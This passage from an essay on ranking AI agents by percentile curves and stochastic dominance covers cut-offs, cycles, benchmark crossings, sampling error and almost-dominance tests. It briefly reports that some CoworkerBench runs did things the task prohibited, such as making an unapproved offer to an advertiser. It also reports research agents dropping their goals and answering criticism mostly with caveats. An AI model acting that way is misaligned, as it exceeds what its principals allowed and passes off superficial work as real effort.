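The cut-off at half is also a choice, but the result here doesn't depend on it very closely. Any cut-off from the 30th to the 60th percentile gives the same rankings of the four agents. A cut-off at the 70th percentile includes Narrow's first perfect score and gives the same rankings as the full range. At the 20th percentile, Failing and Narrow have only zeros, so the order becomes total, with Steady first, Shallow second and the other two tied.

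Lowering the cut-off can remove a crossing between two curves but cannot create one, so fewer pairs are incomparable and more may tie. At the 0th percentile, the comparison uses only the worst score, and in XLand the impossible tasks would make every agent tie. By choosing the cut-off, the evaluator decides how much of an agent's better performance can keep it from being dominated.

### Dominance and what users value

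Dominance over the full range, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance, can be defined equivalently by how users value scores. A *valuation* is any rule that assigns a worth to each score and never assigns a lower worth to a higher score. For example, one valuation might count every extra point equally, while another might count a task as worth 1 if the score reaches a pass mark and 0 otherwise. A's curve is nowhere below B's exactly when A's average worth is at least as high as B's under every valuation.

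*Stochastic Dominance*, a set of MIT lecture notes, proves this for gambles over money. The proof is simpler for two agents on a finite number of equally weighted tasks. Suppose first that A's curve is nowhere below B's. Pair the two agents' scores in order, from lowest to highest. A's score is at least as high as B's in every pair, so any valuation gives it at least as much worth. A's average worth is therefore at least as high as B's.

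Suppose that A's curve is below B's somewhere, say at the third-lowest of ten scores. Let the pass mark be B's third-lowest score. B reaches it on at least eight tasks, because its seven higher-ranked scores are at least as high. A reaches it on at most seven, because its three lowest scores all fall short. A valuation that assigns 1 to a pass and 0 to a fail therefore gives B the higher average. The same argument works at any other position, so A's average is at least as high as B's under every valuation only if A's curve is nowhere below B's.

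The proof also shows how to find two users who disagree about an incomparable pair. Failing's third-lowest score is 0.7, against 0.5 for Steady. A user whose pass mark is 0.7 gets eight finished tasks from Failing and five from Steady. Steady's lowest score is 0.4, against 0 for Failing. A user whose pass mark is 0.4 gets ten finished tasks from Steady and eight from Failing.

Some valuations give two agents the same average even though one dominates the other. With a pass mark of 0.2, for example, Steady and Shallow both pass all ten tasks, although Steady dominates. But a valuation that always gives higher scores more value will give the dominant agent a higher average. If the valuation is the score itself, this means the dominant agent has a higher mean score. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this result to compare an expert's distribution of rewards with that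 of a system that learns from the expert.

Pass marks also explain why published plots of the same scores can look so different. Researchers use at least three kinds:

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | The dominant agent's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile curve | percentile of tasks | score | is nowhere below the other |
| Performance profile | score | share of tasks with at least that score | is nowhere below the other |
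| Cumulative distribution | score | share of tasks with that score or less | is nowhere above the other |

Agarwal and colleagues use the second kind of plot to define dominance. One method dominates another if, for every score, the share of its results above that score is at least as large as the other method's. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) contains performance profiles for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, with each score divided by the best one observed for that task. At a score of 1, the height of a method's curve is the share of tasks on which it matches the best observed result. Economists and statisticians tend to use the third kind, where a lower curve is better because fewer scores are low.

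The equivalence with valuations fails if the comparison stops at the median. Shallow then dominates Narrow, even though Narrow has the higher average and a user with a pass mark of 0.5 gets four finished tasks from Narrow and none from Shallow. If A dominates B up to the median, it is still true that for any pass mark B reaches on more than half of the tasks, A reaches it on at least as many. This is not guaranteed for pass marks that B reaches on half of the tasks or fewer. Stopping at the median therefore builds in a preference for breadth that some users do not share, whereas dominance over the full range assumes only that higher scores are better.

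### What sorting discards

Task-by-task dominance implies dominance over the full range, but the reverse is not always true, because sorting discards which task each score came from. Dominance over the full range pairs scores by rank. The MIT notes describe the same idea for gambles. When one gamble dominates another, each outcome of the worse gamble can be replaced with one at least as good so that the result has exactly the better gamble's distribution. For agents, A dominates B if A's tasks can be matched with B's tasks so that A scores at least as well in every match and better in at least one. Task-by-task dominance requires this to hold when each task is matched with itself.

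Sorted scores alone can sometimes establish task-by-task dominance. For example, Steady's lowest score is 0.4 and Shallow's highest is 0.3, so Steady must be better on every task. In most other cases, the evaluator needs the original table of results to see which scores belong to which tasks.

With the median cut-off, an agent that dominates another task by task may only tie with it. After learning its fifth task, Narrow is better than before on one task and equal on the rest, but its curve up to the median is unchanged. Still, an agent that is at least as good as another on every task can never have a lower curve.

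### Incomparable agents and cycles

A comparison can fail to give a total order in two ways. It may leave some pairs without a winner, as dominance does, or it may give every pair a winner but contain cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Stooke and colleagues say that their aims for a general agent do not define a total order, and they cite Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), whose *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* is largely about cycles.

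That paper studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *transitive* game, every agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference between their ratings, so the agent with the highest rating beats everyone. In a *cyclic* game, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

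In their simplest cyclic example, agents are points on a disc. Each agent beats every opponent less than half a turn away in one direction and loses to those less than half a turn away in the other. Three agents spaced evenly around the disc beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so none is best. Training an agent to beat its latest opponent can move it around the disc without making it stronger overall.

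Percentile dominance cannot form a cycle. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A's curve is nowhere below B's and B's is nowhere below C's, so A's is nowhere below C's. C therefore cannot dominate A, because its curve would have to be above A's somewhere. The same argument applies to curves that stop at the median.

Agents that beat each other in a cycle may tie in this order. Suppose three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and each of three tasks is a round against one of these players. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so each agent gets one of each score and all three have the same percentile curve.

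| Agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Sorted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Head to head, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. Comparing their scores task by task gives the same cycle, since each winner outscores the agent it beats on two of the three tasks. But all three agents have the same percentile curve.

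The choice of co-players can hide such a cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle the evaluator has only partly seen. If the tasks include only the rounds against rock and paper, Rock scores 0 and 0.5 while Paper scores 0.5 and 1, so Paper dominates Rock. Likewise, Scissors dominates Paper if the co-players are paper and scissors, and Rock dominates Scissors if they are scissors and rock. An evaluator who combined these three results would get a cycle, although no cycle is possible within any one task set.

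## Why failures, narrow skill and shallow breadth make agents incomparable

Five of the six pairs among the four invented agents are incomparable over the full range, and three weaknesses explain the crossings. The Failing agent scores zero on two tasks, the Narrow agent can do only four, and the Shallow agent does every task badly. Each can still be a better choice than some of the others, depending on what the user needs.

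### Complete failures

Failing scores zero on two of its ten tasks, so its curve is at zero up to the 20th percentile and above Steady's from there on. Those two zeros would prevent it from dominating Steady even if it had perfect scores on the other eight tasks.

Which agent is better depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a user values each task at its score but loses an extra amount c whenever the agent scores zero. Failing's scores add up to 7.0 with two zeros, and Steady's add up to 6.5 with none, so Failing is worth 7.0 − 2c and Steady is worth 6.5. Failing is better if c is below 0.25, and Steady is better if c is above it. The loss c is small for a programmer whose tests catch every failure, because little is lost beyond the time it takes to redo the job. It is far above 0.25 for a clinic that discovers a wrong dose after the patient has taken it.

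*CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents everyday work in an organisation with coworkers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a curve on it somewhat like Failing's. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, Astra succeeded every time on 47, sometimes on 32 and never on 15. If a task's score is the share of successful runs, the curve is at 0 for the bottom 16% of tasks and at 1 for the top half.

On 16 of the 32 mixed tasks, a failing run did something the task prohibited. In one task, some runs made an advertiser an unapproved offer. A percentile curve doesn't show this, because harmful runs and runs that do nothing both score zero. An evaluator who cares about the difference could give harmful runs a negative score.

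### Narrow skill

Narrow's curve is 0 up to the 60th percentile and 1 above it, so it crosses the curve of any agent that scores above 0 on more than four tasks but is perfect on fewer than four. This is true of all three other agents.

A user who needs perfect results gets four from Narrow, two from Failing and none from Steady or Shallow. Mathematicians are often in this position, since a proof with a gap does not establish its result. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that for some goals, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and a higher rate adds little. This argument is strongest when failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise. A small firm that wants one assistant for all its work should prefer Steady, because Narrow would be useless for six jobs in ten.

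Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows a similar split between tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering with three attempts per task. It succeeded in all three attempts on 41.7% of web tasks and in none on 38.9%, so about 81% were all or nothing. Its overall success rate on web tasks was 52.8%. If every task had had that same chance of success, only about 25% would have been all or nothing. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from differences between tasks, not luck.

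### Shallow breadth

Shallow's curve is flat at 0.3. It starts above the curves of Failing and Narrow and ends below them. Nobody who prefers higher scores has a reason to choose Shallow over Steady, but some users should choose it over the other two. For example, a historian may need rough translations of ten letters to decide which letters deserve a proper translation. Shallow provides all ten, Failing provides eight and Narrow provides four.

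It matters whether a score of 0.3 is a quality grade or a success rate. If it is a grade, Shallow produces a poor result every time, whereas if it is a success rate, Shallow produces a good result three times in ten, and a user who can recognise success can try again. With ten independent attempts, Shallow's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, on any given task. Failing and Narrow stay at zero on the tasks they cannot do, however often they try. But a user who needs three successes in a row gets them from Shallow less than 3% of the time.

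Neither calculation affects dominance over the full range, but both can change which of two incomparable agents does better on average.

Whether scores are success rates or quality grades also affects the case for Steady. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistent outcomes as part of reliability, because users have trouble when they cannot predict whether a second run will give the same result. If scores are success rates, Narrow is consistent, since it always succeeds on four tasks and always fails on six, while Steady's results vary on every task. Steady is the dependable choice only if scores are quality grades, or if the user cares more about avoiding tasks the agent always fails than about predicting the result of each run.

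### Crossings between current agents

Published results rarely include whole percentile curves, but a few counts can show that two curves cross. Three recent benchmarks repeat each task several times, so the share of successful attempts can serve as the score. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write programs that make a robot handle objects. In *CWE-bench* (2026), they repair security flaws in software.

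| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks solved at least once | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE | Gemini 4 Argon | 19 of 69 | 10.1% of attempts succeeded |
| Multi-step SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 of 69 | 17.8% of attempts succeeded |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 19 of 25 | 49.3% of attempts succeeded |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 14 of 25 | 45.3% of attempts succeeded |
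| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 198 of 250 | 132 tasks solved every time |
| CWE-bench | GPT-6 Astra | 182 of 250 | 138 tasks solved every time |

In each pair, the first agent has fewer zeros, so the second cannot dominate it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon cannot dominate Claude Fable 5.1 either, because Gemini's average is lower. Gemini is also shallower. On the tasks it solved at least once, about 37% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 72% for Fable.

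The *CodeActionBench* pair uses the same model with two different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. With three attempts per task, the reference harness had 37 successes across 19 tasks, and Claude Code had 34 across 14. The reference harness succeeded at least once on each of its five weakest solved tasks, so it had at most 32 successes on its 14 best. Claude Code had 34 on its own 14 best, so its curve must be higher somewhere in that range. The reference harness's curve is higher over the next five tasks, where Claude Code had no successes, so the two agents are incomparable.

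In *CWE-bench*, the curves for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cross below the median, which is the 125th-lowest score, so the median cut-off would not rank the pair. Opus 5.5 is higher from the 53rd- to the 68th-lowest score, where GPT-6 Astra still has zeros. GPT-6 Astra is higher from the 113th to the 118th, where it already has perfect scores and Opus 5.5 does not.

Some of these margins are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another agent in *CWE-bench*, solved 184 tasks at least once, so GPT-6 Astra cannot dominate it. Yet DeepSeek's success rate on a single attempt was 6.6 percentage points lower, and two or three lucky attempts could have been enough to prevent dominance.

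### How well the order captures XLand's three aims

Stooke and colleagues are only partly right when they argue that their order captures their three aims for a general agent: few catastrophic failures, competence on many tasks, and broad ability ahead of narrow skill.

A dominant agent never has more complete failures than its rival, but having fewer is not enough to dominate. Shallow has no complete failures and Failing has two, yet neither dominates the other because Failing is better at the other eight positions.

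If one agent dominates another over the full range, it reaches any given standard on at least as many tasks, which fits the aim of wide competence. This is not guaranteed with the median cut-off, which ranks Shallow above Narrow even though Narrow does four tasks perfectly.

The team needs the cut-off for its third aim because Narrow and Shallow are unranked over the full range. However, the cut-off requires very little breadth. An agent that scores 0.01 on six tasks and zero on four has a fifth-lowest score of 0.01. Narrow's fifth-lowest score is 0, so this nearly useless agent dominates Narrow up to the median.

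The preference for breadth also ends abruptly. If Narrow learned a fifth task perfectly, it would still rank below Shallow. If it learned a sixth, it would be perfect on 60% of the tasks and score zero on the rest, so its scores up to the median would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Shallow has 0.3 five times, which is higher than Narrow's first four scores but lower than its fifth, so the two would be incomparable.

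### Tasks that no agent can do

Impossible tasks give every agent the same zeros. These zeros don't affect a comparison over the full range, but they leave fewer of the original scores in a comparison that stops at the median. Suppose an evaluator adds six impossible tasks to the original ten. The median is now the eighth-lowest of 16 scores, so the comparison covers the six shared zeros and only the two lowest of each agent's original scores. Those two scores are zeros for both Failing and Narrow, so these agents now tie. If the evaluator adds ten impossible tasks, all four agents tie.

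This hardly matters in XLand because only a few percent of the test tasks are impossible. If 5% are impossible, the median score across all tasks is at about the 47th percentile of scores on the possible ones.

Tasks that are possible but too hard for every current agent have the same effect, and difficult benchmarks contain many of them. In *Multi-step SWE*, all nine models failed the same 38 of the 69 tasks, so every model's median is zero and all nine would tie under the cut-off. Over the full range, the other 31 tasks could still separate them.

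*FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives a similar result. It deletes a research contribution from a paper's code and asks agents to match it. It gave 12 agents one attempt at each of 48 tasks, and every agent failed the same 16. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58%, and every other agent passed fewer than half. If we compare scores only up to the median, Opus 5.5 therefore dominates the other 11, which all tie at zero.

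Strict scoring can also give a near miss a score of zero. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents build software from scratch, and a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. Claude Opus 5.5, running in the OpenCode harness, failed one task despite passing 505 of 507 tests and another despite passing 387 of 388.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by rescoring existing runs. One of its benchmarks, HarveyAI-Lab, has 1,000 legal tasks, with runs from five models. Only 0.17% of the runs passed every check, but the average run passed 29% of its checks. The scores were much less even than those of agents like Shallow, though the average alone might suggest such agents. About 30% of the runs passed at least half of their checks, so the rest must have averaged roughly 20% or less.

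All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes better than partial credit. A contract that lacks one essential clause may pass nearly every check and still be worthless to the client. Whether a zero is a catastrophic failure depends on whether an almost correct result would have been of any use.

### The dispute over preferring breadth

XLand favours broad agents, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI research should aim for outstanding specialists. Their main reason is that resources are limited, so a system that devotes all its capacity to a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same capacity over many. They compare this with biology and markets, where competition tends to favour organisms and firms that suit a particular niche.

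They also point to *negative transfer*, in which training a neural network on one task makes it worse at another because the two tasks compete for the same capacity. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, a program that made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures. Its designers tailored both the program and its training to that problem.

In a set of ten scientific tasks of which only one concerns protein structure, AlphaFold would score zero on nine. Under the median cut-off, it would tie with a program that does nothing. Over the full range, another agent could dominate it only if that agent's top score were at least as high.

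Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the idea of general intelligence. They reply that this group confuses it with *universal intelligence*, the ability to act well in every computable environment. On their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and within real limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

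That exchange does little to settle how to rank agents, because evaluators choose tasks that people care about rather than sampling from all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem does not show that a broad agent must lose to specialists on tasks with a common structure. They accept that training on several such tasks can help. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether broad training helps or hinders on the tasks in question.

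In XLand, Stooke and colleagues gave their broadly trained agent about 30 minutes of further training on a new task. This often improved its performance drastically, while agents that started from scratch frequently failed altogether. The result is a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' case against breadth, because they want to judge AI systems by how fast they learn new tasks. XLand is a favourable setting for transfer, though, because its tasks share the same controls and similar physics.

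Robotics offers a more direct test, because general models now compete there with systems trained specifically to control robots. *RoboColosseum* (2026) compared the two in 901 paired trials. The general model made more progress in 394, the specialised system did in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, the general models were ahead by 5.3 percentage points.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that a general model ranked first on short tasks but eighth on tasks that need high precision. Its success rate fell from 60.6% on low-precision tasks to 11.3% on high-precision ones. Seven systems did better than it on high-precision tasks but worse on short ones, so neither it nor any of the seven can dominate the other task by task.

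These results suggest that specialists don't always perform best on the tasks they specialize in, but they also show that a strong average can hide a specialist's advantage on particular tasks.

Part of the dispute is about how to build a broad system, not whether breadth is useful. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists where necessary, and a program that sends each task to a suitable specialist is itself a broad agent. *CWE-bench* gives some idea of the possible gain. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, but together they solved 226. To get the full gain, a user would have to know which agent to use for each task.

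### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Most of these benchmarks use tasks where success is easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an agent may look like Steady on an ordinary benchmark but more like Narrow on a wider set of tasks.

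They cite an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They repeatedly had AI tools review their drafts, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Neither spent half of its model budget. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

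Two papers make a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and newer models have appeared. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

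The two studies are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated measurements on the same open-ended tasks.

Leaving out open-ended tasks does not change a ranking over the full range if both agents would score zero on all of them. But if the agent that is weaker on verifiable tasks succeeds at some open-ended ones, the curves may cross.

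## Allowing for sampling error and small violations

A percentile curve is an estimate if the tasks are a sample from a larger set or if an agent's score on a task varies from run to run. Noise can make one of two equally good agents appear to dominate the other, or make two curves cross when one agent is actually better at every percentile.

### How often equal agents look ordered

Suppose two agents have the same continuous score distribution, without ties, and each takes its own random sample of n tasks. The chance that one agent's sorted scores are higher than the other's at every position is 2/(n + 1), which is 20% for 9 tasks and 2% for 99.

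To see why, put all 2n scores in one list from lowest to highest, and replace each score with the letter of its agent. Since the agents are equally good, every order of n As and n Bs is equally likely. Draw the list as a path that goes up a step for each B and down a step for each A. A's kth-lowest score is above B's kth-lowest if the kth B comes before the kth A. A therefore leads at every position exactly when the path never drops below its starting level.

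Counting the paths that do drop below the start is easier. Each such path has a first point one step below the start. After that point, it has one more up step than down steps, because it must finish level. If we swap the ups and downs after that point, the path finishes two steps below the start, with n − 1 ups and n + 1 downs. Every path with those numbers of steps comes from exactly one original path, since repeating the swap undoes it. The number of these paths is n/(n + 1) times the number with n ups and n downs, so that fraction of the original paths drop below the start. The remaining 1/(n + 1) never do, so A leads everywhere with probability 1/(n + 1), and so does B. With nine tasks there are 48,620 possible orders, and each agent leads everywhere in 4,862 of them.

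In 1876, Charles Darwin asked Francis Galton for help in comparing the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Galton sorted each group by height and counted the positions at which the crossed plant was taller. He found 13 out of 15 and thought this decisive. Gross and Holland (1968), in *The Distribution of Galton's Statistic*, call tests based on this count among the oldest that assume no particular shape of distribution. *Some Recreational Maths with Sorted Random Variables* (2020) proves, by counting paths, that if there are n positions and no real difference between the groups, every count from 0 to n is equally likely. A result at least as favourable to the crossed plants as Galton's therefore has a probability of 3/16 by chance alone, as del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) point out in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*. Leading at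 most positions is weak evidence because neighbouring positions in a sorted list tend to go the same way.

The median cut-off makes false dominance more likely. With nine tasks, the chance that one of two equal agents leads at all five lowest positions is 43%, compared with 20% for all nine positions.

In practice both agents usually take the same tasks, and the chance depends on how their scores are related. If the two scores on each task are independent, it is still 2/(n + 1). But a task that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other, which lowers the chance. In the extreme case, the agents' scores on the same task are so close that both sorted lists put the tasks in the same order. Each position is then a separate coin toss, and with nine tasks the chance that one agent leads at every position is 0.4%. Opposite strengths raise the chance. If the agents' scores on every task add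 up to 1, and each agent's scores are spread symmetrically around 0.5, the chance for nine tasks is 49%.

### Noise within tasks

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true curve that is flat at 0.5. Suppose an evaluator runs it four times per task and records the share of successes. All four runs fail with probability (1/2)^4, so the agent scores 0 on about 6% of tasks, and it scores 1 on another 6%. Over 100 tasks, the measured curve rises from 0 to 1 and shows about six complete failures, although the agent can do every task.

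Adding more tasks does not change the expected share of false zeros, but running each task more times reduces it, to 0.4% with eight runs per task.

These false zeros can hide dominance over a worse but more consistent agent. Suppose a second agent produces work of quality 0.4 on every run of every task. The first agent's true curve is higher throughout. But with four runs per task, its measured score is 0 or 0.25 on about 31% of tasks, so the measured curves cross.

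If both agents' scores are success rates over the same number of runs, a true dominance will show up in the sample once there are enough tasks, but it may not with few. For example, if one agent has a success rate of 0.6 on every task and another has 0.5, and each runs four times on ten tasks, there is about a 12% chance that the better agent scores zero on at least one task and the worse agent on none, which is enough to prevent dominance in the sample.

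### Why the lowest percentiles are the hardest to estimate

The bottom of a curve depends on very few results. With 100 tasks, the 1st percentile is a single task's score. If an agent fails completely on 1% of the tasks in the larger set, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those failures. An evaluator needs about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Low scores also tend to be further apart than middling ones, so swapping a few tasks for others usually changes percentiles near the median only slightly but can change low percentiles a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about three times as large at the 1st percentile as at the median. Narrow is an exception because most of its scores are exactly zero, which makes its low percentiles easy to estimate.

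The lowest score is also biased. Adding tasks can lower it but never raise it, so a small task set makes an agent look safer than it is. Noise within tasks makes the agent look less safe, because the lowest-scoring tasks include some on which it was unlucky. To check for this, an evaluator can run those tasks again and use only the new results.

A simple precaution is to ignore differences below a fixed margin, such as the 1% that the XLand team used in training. But a fixed margin doesn't adjust for the number of tasks, or for how much less certain the low percentiles are than the median.

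### What a test can establish

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In Galton's case, the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. Rejecting it establishes dominance only under the assumption that the curves don't cross, which del Barrio and colleagues consider strong.

Economists more often take dominance as the null hypothesis. Failing to reject it then means only that there is too little evidence against dominance. This is a poor basis for calling an agent better, since the less data an evaluator collects, the less likely the test is to reject a false claim of dominance.

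No informative test can use "A does not dominate B" as its null hypothesis, although this would be more useful because rejecting it would establish dominance. Suppose A outscores B on every task except one in a million, where A fails completely and B does not. The curves cross, so A does not dominate B, but a sample of 1,000 tasks would miss those failures 99.9% of the time. The data would then look just like data from an agent that does dominate B. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of falsely claiming dominance, no test is better at detecting it than one that rejects at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data.

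Allowing small violations avoids this problem. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024) explain in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* that the null hypothesis can then be that A falls short of dominating B by at least a stated amount. Rejecting it shows that A comes within that amount of dominating B. Failures on one task in a million no longer prevent this conclusion, because they barely affect the shortfall.

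Researchers usually estimate the sampling error with the *bootstrap*. If there are 100 tasks, a computer draws 100 of them at random with replacement, recalculates both curves and the shortfall, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the resulting shortfalls gives a standard error. To keep the risk of a false claim to 5%, the observed shortfall must be at least 1.64 standard errors below the limit. If both agents took the same tasks, each draw should keep their two scores on a task together.

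The bootstrap is least reliable for rare failures. Failing has two zeros in ten tasks, so about 11% of its resamples contain none. Steady's resamples never contain a score below 0.4, even if Steady would score lower on tasks outside the sample.

### The violation ratio

The usual measure of shortfall is the *violation ratio*, the share of the area between two curves that goes against a claimed dominance. It is 0 if the claim is true and 1 if the other agent dominates. One agent *almost dominates* another if the ratio is below a chosen limit. Leshno and Levy introduced this relation in 2002 to rank two gambles when most but not all decision-makers would prefer the same one.

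Steady and Failing show how it works:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Failing | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady's lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Steady's leads add up to 0.9 and Failing's to 1.4, for a total gap of 2.3. The violation ratio is 0.9/2.3 = 0.39 for the claim that Failing dominates and 1.4/2.3 = 0.61 for the claim that Steady dominates, so Failing is closer to dominance when measured by area.

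Many tests square the gaps before adding them up. Steady's squared leads add up to 0.41 and Failing's to 0.26. Failing's violation ratio is now 0.41/0.67 = 0.61 and Steady's is 0.39, so Steady is nearer to dominance. Squaring makes one lead of 0.4 worth four leads of 0.2 instead of two, which gives Failing's two complete failures more weight. Calling either agent "almost" dominant therefore involves a value judgement about how much large gaps matter.

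The area version always favours the agent with the higher average, because the difference between the two sums of leads is the difference in total score. Baíllo and colleagues show that this ratio depends only on the difference in means and the total gap. With a limit of 0.5, almost dominance by area reproduces the ranking by average. A limit of 0.2 is stricter and requires the difference in means to be more than 60% of the average gap between the curves. For Steady and Failing, the difference is only about 22% of that gap, so they stay unranked.

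Squaring the gaps rewards large leads anywhere on the curve, rather than specifically penalising failures. Suppose one agent scores 0.3 on all ten tasks, and another scores 0.2 on eight and 0.7 on two. Their averages are equal. The second agent is worse at eight of the ten positions, but its violation ratio with squared gaps is only 0.2.

With squared gaps, almost dominance can also go round in a cycle, so it need not be a partial order. Here are three agents' sorted scores on three tasks:

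| Agent | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

X has a violation ratio of 0.47 against Y, Y has 0.47 against Z, and Z has 0.11 against X. With a limit of 0.5, each agent almost dominates the next in a cycle, so none ranks first. The area version cannot produce a cycle because the agent that almost dominates always has the higher average.

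### Early uses with language models

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) brought the squared version into language processing research to compare neural networks whose results depend on random choices made during training. Its distributions were therefore over training runs with different random seeds and settings, not over tasks. The paper reanalysed 510 published comparisons between networks that label words in text, for example as nouns or verbs.

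A rule that required both a higher mean and a smaller spread picked a winner in 49% of the 510 comparisons. The Mann–Whitney test picked one in about 1%, and almost dominance picked one in all of them. The result for almost dominance is less impressive than it sounds, because the limit on its ratio was 0.5. Two models' ratios against each other add up to 1, so unless they are equal, one is below 0.5 and only sampling error can prevent a verdict. The 1% doesn't measure how often strict dominance held, because the Mann–Whitney test was used to check whether a random score from one model tends to exceed a random score from the other, which is a weaker condition.

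One of their examples shows the effect squaring can have. They compared training with and without variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

| | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.885 | 0.877 |
| Median score | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Lowest score | 0.012 | 0.555 |
| Highest score | 0.910 | 0.900 |

The test favoured training without dropout, with a violation ratio of about 0.03, even though dropout had the higher mean, median and maximum. The area version would have favoured dropout. Dror and colleagues defend their result by arguing that dropout's very low scores make future performance uncertain. That is a good reason for someone who can train only one network, but a team that trains many and keeps the best would prefer dropout.

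A limit of 0.5 also makes it easy to find differences that do not matter. When Dror and colleagues compared sets of scores with slightly noisy copies of themselves, 95% of the ratios fell between about 0.40 and 0.63. They concluded that a limit of 0.4 would keep false positives below 5%. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) reimplemented the test in *deep-significance* and recommended a limit of 0.2 after simulations with several kinds of distribution. At that limit, the test gave no more false positives than standard tests but missed more real differences.

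*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* applied the idea to distributions over prompts, which is closer to comparing agents over tasks. It compared 12 instruction-following models on 5,000 prompts and combined eight automatic quality measures into one score per response. Testing each pair of models in both directions takes 132 tests. If all the models were equally good, a 5% error rate per test would produce six or seven false claims on average. The study therefore divided the permitted error rate by the number of pairs.

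It also offered a method that needs no limit and ranks each model by its average violation ratio against all the others. This method always gives a complete ranking without cycles, but adding or removing a model can change the order of the rest.

Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats others, ignoring the margin. But it came close to last in the rankings based on dominance, because its worst responses were very poor. The study also tested second-order dominance, which compares running totals of the sorted scores. The resulting rankings agreed fairly well with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75.

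A second experiment ranked five models by the toxicity of their continuations of 20,000 prompts. MPT 30B came first (least toxic) and Llama 2 70B last. The ranking depended on the toxicity scorer's input as well as on the test. Falcon 40B came fourth when the scorer received only the model's text, but second when it also received the prompt.

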